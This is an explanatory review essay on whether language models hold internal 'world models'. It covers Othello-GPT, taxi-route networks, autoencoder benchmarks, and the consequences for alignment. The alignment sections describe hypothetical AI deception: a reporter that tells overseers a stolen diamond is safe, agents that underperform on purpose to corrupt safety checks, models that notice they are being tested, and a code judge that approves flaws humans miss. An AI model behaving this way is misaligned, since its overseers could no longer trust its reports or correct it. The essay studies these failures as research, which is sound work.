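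In an even simpler test, the models were asked to continue the walk. They usually gave a valid next word if the walk was part of their own reply, but often failed if it was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. The activations resembled the grid about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations learned this way are largely "inert", meaning that a probe can detect them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

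This is good evidence that a well-shaped representation doesn't show that a model uses it, though calling the representation "inert" goes somewhat beyond the evidence. An accuracy of 40% on the two-step rule is far above guessing among 16 words, so some information about the layout affected the answers. Continuing the walk correctly doesn't show that a model used the grid either, because after "stone" it can repeat any word that followed "stone" earlier and be right. Editing the grid in the activations would be a more direct test.

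Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models answered nearly every question correctly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe what had produced the walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Hints about the layout improved their results. Written reasoning helped, but these models often failed to work out where each word was or to use that information. Othello-GPT's internal board affects its moves, but it was trained to choose moves. Lepori and colleagues required models to use a new map for a new purpose, which is closer to what people expect from a world model.

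### GPT-4 and three people in three seats

Vafa and colleagues tested general-purpose models in 2024 on a much smaller world, in which three people sit in three seats. Each clue is a statement such as "Person A is in seat 1" or "Person B is two seats away from Person C". The state is the set of seating orders that remain possible.

Suppose one list of clues puts A in seat 1 and B in seat 2. Another puts C in seat 3 and A two seats away from C. Both leave only the order A, B, C, so a model with a consistent picture of the seats should accept the statement "B is next to C" after either list. This is the compression test from the taxi study, except that the researchers questioned the model instead of using token probabilities. For each of 100 states, they tried five further statements, and the model failed if it accepted any of them after one list but rejected it after the other. The models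 could reason in writing before answering.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

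GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole order, but on the compression test it was consistent for only 21% of states. Models that solved more puzzles were not reliably more consistent, since GPT-3.5 solved fewer than GPT-4 and scored higher on compression. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on compression, but their table gives 53% for the larger Qwen.

These scores look worse than the underlying error rate because all five pairs of verdicts must agree. Suppose a model misjudges 16% of statements, independently each time. Its verdicts after the two lists would differ for 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%, of statements, and the chance that all five pairs agree would be 0.73⁵, or 0.21. GPT-4's score therefore doesn't mean that it usually treated equivalent clues differently. But 16% is a high error rate for a world with six possible arrangements, especially in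 a model that makes no mistakes on the finished puzzles. Perhaps GPT-4 could work out a single order from complete clues but couldn't reliably track several possible orders. The test can't show whether that is the reason because it measures only answers. Every model in the table is also long out of date.

### What current performance shows

AI systems have since solved problems much harder than seating three people. Lepori and colleagues cite a version of Gemini that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, AI systems found mathematical proofs that passed checks by computer and that they couldn't have looked up, because nobody had written them before.

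Some sceptical predictions have failed as a result. If "approximate retrieval" means finding a close match in the training data and adapting it, it can't fully account for what these systems do. Such proofs may recombine known techniques, but so do most human proofs, and a theory of retrieval broad enough to include them no longer predicts a low limit on what these systems can do. Bender and Koller expected a system without meaning to be found out eventually. This looks wrong as a forecast about chatbots, although their argument formally exempts systems that learn from more than text. For the same reason, chatbots don't directly test LeCun and Browning's prediction about systems trained only on language.

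LeCun's argument that language models can't plan has held up less well for whole systems than for the networks inside them, since a system that writes a long proof has to reach intermediate goals. Whether the network itself can plan remains open, because the system could reach those goals by trying many written steps and discarding the bad ones, without any internal model that predicts the effects of its actions.

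Other objections are compatible with models performing well. Bender's claim that language models have no access to meaning doesn't predict how they will score on any test. Mitchell asks whether a model's representations are abstract and easy to use, and Kumar and colleagues trained a network that drew a skull perfectly even though its internal representation was badly organised. A correct proof can't answer these objections, because the proof doesn't show how the system found it.

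It may be unclear whether an AI agent's abilities come from its language model or from the software around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the program that writes its prompts, calls its tools and manages its state. Some of what looks like a world model could therefore be in files and tools outside the network. In mathematics, a program can also check each attempt, so a system that is wrong or inconsistent most of the time can still produce a correct proof, whereas no such check protects a taxi that takes a wrong turn.

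## How the dispute has redirected research

The dispute has clearly affected interpretability research (the study of what networks compute internally) and, to a smaller extent, training methods. This influence is on record when a paper gives an Othello experiment as its reason for using Othello. The dispute's effect on investment is much harder to establish. If a company starts building world models around the time of a critical experiment, the timing alone doesn't show that the experiment influenced the decision.

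### Board games as a benchmark

In 2022 Li and colleagues described Othello as a "testbed for interpretability", because a short program can compute the true board after every move. Knowing the true board became more useful as sparse autoencoders spread. These tools, which Spies and colleagues used on their maze networks, split activations into thousands of features. In an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of the correct features to check them against. Researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how few features were active at once and how well they reproduced the activations, but neither measure shows that a feature means anything.

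Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used chess and Othello to supply the missing list. They chose these games because earlier findings suggested that Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess network represent the board, which a good autoencoder should then recover. They listed 768 facts about a chess position (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 about an Othello position, then trained more than 500 autoencoders on each network and scored them in two ways.

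An invented example shows the difference between the scores. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 95 of 1,000 positions. One feature switches on in 40 positions, 38 of which have the knight. Another switches on in 60 different positions and catches the remaining 57 knights. Each feature is right 95% of the time when it is on (its precision), but they find only 40% and 60% of the knights (their recall). The usual way to combine the two figures is

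*F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

which gives 0.56 for the first feature and 0.74 for the second. Coverage takes the best single feature for each fact, here 0.74, and averages over all the facts. Board reconstruction uses every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 and predicts a knight whenever any of them is on. Together the two features find all 95 knights with five false alarms, for a score of 0.97. (Karvonen and colleagues average this score over boards, not facts, but the idea is the same.)

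| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders captured most of the board but seldom represented a fact with its own feature, and they recovered less than probes trained with the right answers. Autoencoders with 8,192 features did better than those with 4,096 on both new measures, but no better on the old ones.

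Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no credit for a feature that represents something the researchers didn't think to put on their list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a second weakness. In chess, an autoencoder scored 0.52 on reconstruction at the first layer, where probes find little of the board, but only when pieces still on their starting squares were counted. Presumably a feature can get those pieces right without tracking the game.

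Researchers still use the board-game method, but it is no longer the main way to compare autoencoders. Within a year, two of its designers, Karvonen and Rager, published a broader benchmark with colleagues. *SAEBench* (2025) scored over 200 autoencoders in general-purpose language models on eight measures, and it lists board games among several earlier approaches that each covered a single aspect of quality. Where researchers need known features, they can now generate artificial data, as in *SynthSAEBench* (2026). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used an artificial model with 16,384 known features to check whether other scores could be trusted.

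Researchers still use Othello itself. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) trains networks on variants of the game, including one in which discs never turn over. In *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba used the 2024 scores to choose among eight autoencoders, five of which Karvonen's group had released.

### A training objective tested on the critics' data

The critiques of world models produced new tests, such as the compression test on taxi routes and the inductive bias probe. They also gave people who design training methods something to aim at. Teoh and colleagues cite studies on both sides, then propose a change to training that should make a network's activations behave more like the state of a world. Their method, next-latent prediction, adds a second task:

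1. The network reads a sequence and produces a vector *hₜ* at its last layer, from which it predicts the next token as usual.
2. A small helper network receives only *hₜ* and the token that actually came next, *xₜ₊₁*. It predicts the main network's next vector: *ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)*.
3. Training penalises the gap between this prediction and the real *hₜ₊₁*, and any difference between the token probabilities that the two vectors imply.
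4. The helper can apply its own predictions repeatedly. On the taxi rides it practised up to eight moves ahead.

An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier move, so nothing forces it to keep an up-to-date summary. The helper can't, so when the taxi turns east at a corner, the helper has to work out the next vector from *hₜ* and "east" alone.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network performs both tasks perfectly, *hₜ* contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. This doesn't guarantee a compact representation, because a vector that stored the taxi's whole route would also meet that condition, and two routes to the same corner could still produce different vectors. The evidence for compactness is experimental. On the taxi data, the last-layer vectors effectively occupied 53 dimensions, compared with 160 after ordinary training. But a network trained with an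 older method, predicting several tokens at once, used 58 dimensions and handled random detours just as well (95% of rides). It had a lower compression score than Teoh and colleagues' network (0.64 compared with 0.71), and slightly fewer of its ordinary routes were valid (98.1% compared with 98.7%).

Beckmann and colleagues later examined two of these networks, which were the same size and trained on the same random walks, and found that the new objective had changed internal workings more than behaviour.

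| | Next-token training | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Next intersection read by the street probes | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Streets passing the steering test (top five) | 39.7% | 17.5% |
| Intersections where moving the taxi worked in most cases | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Steps with the taxi at the wrong intersection | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Recovery from such a slip within five moves | 91.2% | 77.4% |
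| Rides without an illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The largest gain, on the street probes, is also the least surprising, because those probes predict the next intersection from the current activations and a move, and the helper network trained the activations to support a similar prediction. The slips are more informative. Next-latent prediction more than halved them, but the network recovered from a smaller share of those that remained. Multiplying the slip rate by the share that lasted gives roughly five lasting slips per 10,000 steps for both networks, which may be why they navigated about equally well. The ten-point advantage on detours that Teoh and colleagues reported shrank to one point here, on a harder version of the test in which each detour was the legal move the network rated least likely. Beckmann and colleagues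 conclude that the choice of training data matters more than the objective.

The method helped more on some other problems. On a puzzle that involves making a target number from a few given ones, it raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8% while looking only one step ahead. The gains on ordinary language were small. The best version, with 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, averaged 59.2% on a set of standard multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, but predicted the next word slightly worse. It could also generate text up to 3.3 times faster, because the helper drafts several tokens ahead and the main network only checks them. Developers might well adopt the method for its speed, without considering world models.

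Teoh and colleagues took their idea from reinforcement learning, where programs had been predicting their own future internal states for years. Their test and part of their motivation came from the dispute.

### Companies built around explicit world models

Investors have funded several companies working on world models, though their reasons are harder to establish than the amounts. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, had already founded World Labs in April 2024, and it raised $230 million within months, according to 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English article. In June 2026, Amazon joined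 the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million round for Odyssey, which builds models that simulate the physical world, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

Doubt about language models certainly played a part. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun called language models a dead end when he explained the move at a conference. Louis Castricato gave a different reason in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. He left a doctorate on language models at Brown University because he thought only applications were left to work on, and founded Overworld, which builds interactive game worlds. Others in the same story talk about robots, including Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that chatbots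 can't pick up a coffee mug.

None of these reasons refers to an experiment on what language models represent internally. The dates also give little support to such a link, since LeCun published his argument in 2022, before the taxi and orbit studies, and World Labs was founded two months before the taxi study appeared. The clearest connection is in journalism, where 蒋 uses the taxi network's trouble with detours to explain why people want an alternative to language models, and gives robotics as the main reason investors are interested. The experiments gave the companies' supporters a good example, but there is no sign that they influenced investment. Most of the money still goes to language-model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to which investors are committing trillions of dollars, according to the Associated Press story.

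These companies mean something different by "world model". LeCun defines it as whatever lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions, and a company can build that in. His preferred design hides part of a video and trains a network to predict an abstract description of the missing part instead of its pixels. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with him on such systems, said in the same article that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract description contains anything useful. Researchers developed probes and interventions to address much the same problem in language models.

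### Who checked whom

The groups in this dispute have been unusually willing to share their models and code. Li and colleagues released Othello-GPT, and within a year Nanda, working with Martin Wattenberg, a coauthor of both papers, found that it represents the board linearly. Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators tried to overturn that result and couldn't. Beckmann and colleagues analyzed networks released by Vafa's group and by Teoh's, using the critics' test code.

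The result that most complicated the Othello findings came from the claimants' side. Four students in a programme that Nanda had created proposed the bag of heuristics. Two of them, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, also worked on the board-game benchmark, and Karvonen had published the chess network a few months earlier. The students reported the finding on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and Cao and colleagues cite the forum post for it more than two years later. A peer-reviewed workshop paper on rule-based neurons followed in 2025.

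Most of the central experiments passed peer review, including those on Othello, taxis and orbits, but much of the argument about what they meant took place faster, on blogs and social media. Wes Gurnee announced the map in Llama-2 in a social media post, Gary Marcus replied on his blog within days, and Mitchell and Ziming Liu set out their views in their own posts. One drawback of this speed was that Gurnee's post claimed more than the paper did, and people argued about the stronger claim.

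Sharing also has a less obvious drawback. Many findings about "Othello networks" come from one set of weights from 2022. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses that network again to examine how well one could predict the board if no disc ever turned over. This baseline is useful, but repeated studies of one network can't show that another would give the same results, which makes Yuan and Søgaard's seven new networks valuable. Shared data can also pass on defects. Cao and colleagues discovered that a widely available file of random Othello games had been cut off at 45 megabytes after sorting, so one of the four opening moves starts 10.8% of the games instead of 25%.

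### What the funding does and doesn't imply

The Othello-GPT paper lists grants from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk among other causes, and the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Both grants went to David Bau, one of the six authors. The paper also lists fellowships from Harvard and the Siebel programme, and a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Three contributors to the board-game benchmark also had grants for their work from Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund or Manifund.

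This shows that funders worried about AI thought interpretability worth paying for, and they probably helped the field grow. It is not evidence that they influenced the result. It isn't clear which result they would have wanted, since a network with a readable model of its world might seem either more dangerous or easier to supervise. Anyone who suspects bias can download the network and check. Rager, one of the people with a Manifund grant in 2024, helped write the post on heuristics that year.

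Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. LeCun's company is worth more if language models are a dead end, while the larger interests, such as OpenAI's, depend on language models succeeding.

### Whether the effort was well spent

The case that it was rests on experiments that would make little sense without the earlier argument. Cao and colleagues start from the critics' complaint that reading a board out of a network reveals little about whether the network follows the rules. So they tested the rules. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations could tell legal moves from illegal ones 89% of the time. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next,

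*dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖*

and looks for a point after which the steps become unusually short. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, and about 75% when it used the best autoencoder's features. Guessing would give 50%. This is a modest result and only a correlation, as they point out, but it concerns how the game changes, which the 2022 experiments did not test directly.

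The case against the dispute's usefulness is that people spent four years arguing about a term nobody had clearly defined. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a program that only chooses actions can be said to contain an implicit world model. Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI, and LeCun calls it a buzzword, though both have built companies around world models. Mitchell worries that the term has become a label for whatever current systems lack.

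The dispute seems to deserve both the complaints and the credit, as the taxi network shows. Vafa and colleagues wrote that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map", while Beckmann and colleagues called its internal map highly faithful. Both groups were describing the same weights, but the first meant the network's routes and the second meant its stored map. If they had made that distinction from the start, they would have had much less to disagree about, but researchers would perhaps also have had less reason to examine the network's internals.

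## What the dispute means for arguments about AI alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Arguments about it often refer to what a system knows or plans. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that much of the discussion assumes AI systems have goals and a view of how to reach them. In a 2024 preprint, they found strong evidence that language models have internal representations but left open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. So someone could accept every Othello result and still doubt that chatbots plan.

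The arguments also depend on different features of a world model. Asking a system about a hidden fact only requires the system to have a record of that fact, while outwitting its overseers requires it to predict what they will do.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. The trouble is that some actions would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce a reassuring video. A predictor that gets this video right seems to "know" about the tampering, and the developers want to find out what it knows. Their plan has three premises:

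1. The predictor's activations contain facts about the vault that the video doesn't show.
2. Developers can train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using those activations.
3. The reporter will still answer truthfully when people can't check its answers.

The dispute over world models is about the first premise, but Christiano and colleagues mostly worry about the third. In their hypothetical cases, the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault, and they describe two reporters that training might produce to answer it. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

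| What happens | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | It is gone, because the photo is obvious | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | It is there | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so those can go into the training data. Both reporters get all three right and have the same training loss. They differ only in the last case, which is the important one.

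Better labels are of limited help. The person who staged the tampering could supply them, since that person knows about tricks an observer would miss, but a reporter that simulated a more careful observer would fit those labels just as well as an honest one. AI assistants could teach people more about the vault, yet the predictor may still learn some obscure flaw in the electronics far more easily than anyone could explain it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random number to choose among the situations a viewer would consider possible.

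*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about this problem. The first is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one elsewhere, a training method that judges systems only by their behaviour, and has no preference among those that perform equally well, may produce a simulator of the evaluator. The second is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be a simulator. The first result means that such a training method can't guarantee honesty, but honest systems could still be common. It doesn't cover methods that look inside the network or that favour the direct translator in some other way, which is a reason to work on probes.

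Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues don't, and they call a failure of this assumption ontology mismatch. Othello-GPT was a mild example because it represented the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Researchers only had to guess the right terms there, but they can't rely on guessing for a system that has learned things people don't know.

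Most of the dispute is about stronger claims than eliciting knowledge requires. The relevant fact must be decodable and the network must use it, including in cases where people would be fooled, but the network doesn't need a model of everything or a short algorithm for computing the fact. If the sceptics are right, the network often won't represent the relevant fact. The predictor might have learned that certain actions tend to precede reassuring footage without representing tampering, which would leave nothing to elicit. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would probably use some simple heuristics, and if anything they expect this to make an honest reporter harder to train. The diamond would still be in danger, because the system would still be choosing actions by how the video looks.

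### Looking for truth in the activations

A more direct approach is to train a probe to separate true statements from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe could do this for simple facts, even on topics and sentence structures it hadn't been trained on. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had tested an earlier set of probes and found that they failed on sentences with "not" added.

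*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the second result and suggests that the language model matters more than the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found good transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to general question sets. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer matters too. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, and scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, with 0.5 being the score for guessing.

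By the fourth layer, the probe was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it scored about 0 from the fourth layer to the tenth, meaning that it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not", would produce the same result. In the middle layers the probe worked on both kinds of statement, so a researcher could have reported success or failure depending on which layer they chose.

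Probes did worse on harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on statements of this kind scored 0.82 on new ones, so the activations do carry some information about whether they are true. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, and probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. The truth direction for simple facts also changed with the prompt. When the researchers first asked the model whether the statement was correct, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original one.

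These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to train on easy questions and then ask hard ones. But they come from models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check what the models answered. Some of the failures on long sums may have occurred because the model hadn't worked out the sum by the end of the sentence.

Even a probe that passed all these tests would not solve the problem of the two reporters. Everyone agrees that Paris is in France, so a probe trained on such facts could be detecting either truth or what people generally say is true. Friedl and colleagues also distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which matches what the system considers most probable. Researchers have mostly scored truth probes on correctness. To find out what a model believes, they would need cases in which it is confidently wrong, where an honest probe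 should repeat the model's mistake. For the vault, they would also need cases in which the model is right and people are wrong.

### Whether anyone could read thousands of rules

Neel Nanda took the linear board in Othello-GPT as evidence that transformers generally store facts as directions. Because transformers mostly multiply matrices, later layers can easily use a fact stored this way, and people can easily read and edit it. The earlier failure of linear probes had cast doubt on this view, and Nanda wrote that a truly nonlinear board would have been reason for much more pessimism about reverse-engineering networks. Chris Olah had predicted that a linear representation would be found beneath the nonlinear probe's result, while Martin Wattenberg, a coauthor of the Othello paper, had expected a nonlinear one. Nanda called the evidence moderate and warned that Othello is far simpler than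 language.

A readable board also lets researchers study how the early layers compute the board separately from how the later layers use it. The bag of heuristics is a serious obstacle to the first task. Even in a network that only plays a board game, the decision trees that researchers fitted to one layer left more than half of its neurons without a good description.

The importance of the dispute for alignment depends on what interpretability is used for. Monitoring a system for one dangerous fact, such as that it has noticed it is being tested, requires a direction that can be read and that affects the output. Thousands of local rules can produce such a direction, as they apparently do in Othello-GPT, so monitoring is still possible if the sceptics are right about local rules. Certifying that a system will never do a certain thing looks very hard in that case, because it requires understanding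 the rules themselves, including those that rarely apply. Removing an ability also requires understanding the rules, since other rules may still produce it after one is deleted. Nanda's evidence supports the feasibility of monitoring much more than that of certification.

### Why a capable agent might need a model

To deceive its overseers deliberately, a system must not only record the present but also predict what they would see and conclude after each action it could take, and then choose accordingly. LeCun says language models lack such predictions, and Li and colleagues deliberately leave them out of their definition of a world model. So even if a model fully met that definition, this would not show that it can deceive strategically.

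Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what must be true of any agent that is good enough at enough tasks, rather than looking inside a network. They define an agent as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and its depth *n* is the length of the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate *δ* measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*. A world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

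The proof recovers those estimates by giving the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. The agent presses either a left or a right button, then pushes the door ten times. If it pressed the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Button a perfect agent presses |
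|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The agent changes buttons between 2 and 3, which shows that its behaviour fits a door that opens on roughly 30% of pushes. Nobody had to look at its activations or ask it about doors. Longer goals give a more precise answer. If the true probability is *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

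*√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

With *P* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, that is about 0.07. Raising *n* to 10,001 cuts it to 0.007. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average when the agents did well on most long goals.

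An older theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), shows that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The proof covers only agents that are told what has changed, and only decisions that don't themselves change the environment.

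Richens and colleagues say that the 1970 good regulator theorem proved much less than people think, because the "model" in it could be a rule that always takes the same action. Their own theorems are better but have several limits that matter for arguments about deception.

The most important caveat is that an agent "contains" a model, in the theorem's sense, if someone could work out the model by giving the agent enough goals and observing its choices. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would meet this condition, and so would a bag of heuristics that always chose correctly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem therefore can't settle the dispute about what is inside Othello-GPT or ChatGPT, and a sceptic can accept it without changing their position.

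Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals about the very next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Rare events can also be missing from an agent's world model. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same formula with *n* = 101 allows an error of 0.005, five times the probability. Disasters tend to be rare, so an agent could satisfy the theorem even if its world model leaves out the ones people most want it to avoid.

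The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, though agents that act at random need a failure rate below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between its options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes admits that the result is strange. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to hidden states and the agent can reach them by wandering. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it doesn't need to know the hidden world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a more natural result: agents whose environment can be restarted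 must encode a model of what they will observe. These results bear directly on deception because an overseer's beliefs are a hidden state.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems also assume the agent knows which task or environment it is in. A real agent often has to work that out from what has happened so far.

The theorems support one premise in the case for worrying about capable agents. A system that could reliably achieve long goals of almost any kind, including goals about people, would have to act as if it could predict those people. If the sceptics are right about current language models, these models aren't such systems, and we should expect their schemes to fail when they run long or meet something unexpected. That would be reassuring about current models, but it is little evidence about later ones. It also wouldn't rule out false reports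 that involve no scheme, such as when the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because its training rewarded answers that people believed.

### The case for ordinary risks only

Some readers will take the sceptics' results as good news about safety. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. To work against people over a long period, a system has to predict how they will respond.
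2. Language models have no coherent model of the world that would let them do so.
3. The harm they cause will therefore come from their mistakes or from people misusing them.
4. Society already has ways to deal with faulty and misused products, such as testing, liability and limits on who can use them.

The theorems give the first two steps some support. An agent without an accurate model of the world must fail at some goals that take many steps, so it can't be an opponent that always wins. If today's language models lack such a model, there is less reason to spend money looking for secret long-term plans in them and more reason to spend it on making them reliable.

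But an agent that fails at some goals may still achieve harmful ones. A local model of one company's computer network might be enough for a system to do damage there, even if it models everything else poorly. Local rules can also add up to competence, as in Othello.

The third step treats mistakes as accidents that could happen anywhere, but some mistakes occur mainly where people can't catch them. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. It may instead learn to predict the verdicts, which gives the same answers as long as the engineer is right. It would then approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, without any plan and perhaps without any understanding. Friedl and colleagues also discuss goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that merely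 coincided with the intended one during training. Scepticism weakens this part of the worry most, because a system that breaks down in new conditions won't pursue any goal there effectively.

The last step has a different problem, because testing works less well on incoherent systems. An inspector who tested the shortest-route taxi network only on ordinary rides would have approved it without discovering how badly it handled detours. If a system applies one consistent model, its behaviour in the tested cases is some guide to the rest, but if it relies on a patchwork of rules, each untested combination could go wrong separately. When such a system can run code or move money, the harm its failures do to people depends on what it has access to, whether or not it has a world model.

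So the sceptics' results change which failures to expect, without showing that the failures will be small.

### Building the world model in

Another response is to build a world model that people can inspect, instead of hoping that a network contains a good one. Richens and colleagues mention several such proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want an accurate predictive model of a system and its surroundings, so that people can verify that a plan is safe before carrying it out. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", which would answer questions and make predictions without acting on goals of its own.

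Verifying plans requires a model that predicts the effects of actions, covers everything the plan could affect, and predicts rare disasters correctly. That is a higher standard than anything in the Othello or map studies, and verification doesn't depend on what language models contain. The usual objection is that nobody can build such a model for the real world, and that AI systems trained without one will become capable much sooner. Richens and colleagues offer their theorem as a way to overcome this problem. If every sufficiently capable agent contains an accurate model, people could extract it and use it to check the agent's plans, and the model would improve as the agent became more capable.

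The idea is attractive, but the extraction has the same limits as the theorem. The extracted model can be badly wrong about rare events. Whoever extracts it must also describe the possible states in advance, so it can't reveal a kind of thing they hadn't thought of, which is again the problem of ontology mismatch. The method also assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals it is given. An agent that sometimes chose the wrong action on purpose would corrupt the estimates. A safety team would most want to check such agents, but the theorem excludes them by assumption.

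Scientist AI avoids this last problem if it has no goals that give it a reason to mislead anyone. It still has the problem of the two reporters, and Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to it. If people train it by marking its answers, it may learn to give the answers they would mark as correct. The diamond could be at risk even without an agent, because people who choose actions by asking a predictor which ones look best are doing the search themselves.

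If the sceptics are right about language models, there is a stronger case for building explicit world models and less hope of extracting them from existing systems. But developers would probably train much of an explicit model too, so they would have to test whether it had learned how the world works, as researchers have been doing with language models. A safety check that relied on something like Bukowski and colleagues' diffusion model, whose paths looked accurate but didn't conserve energy, could approve a plan based on a physically impossible prediction.
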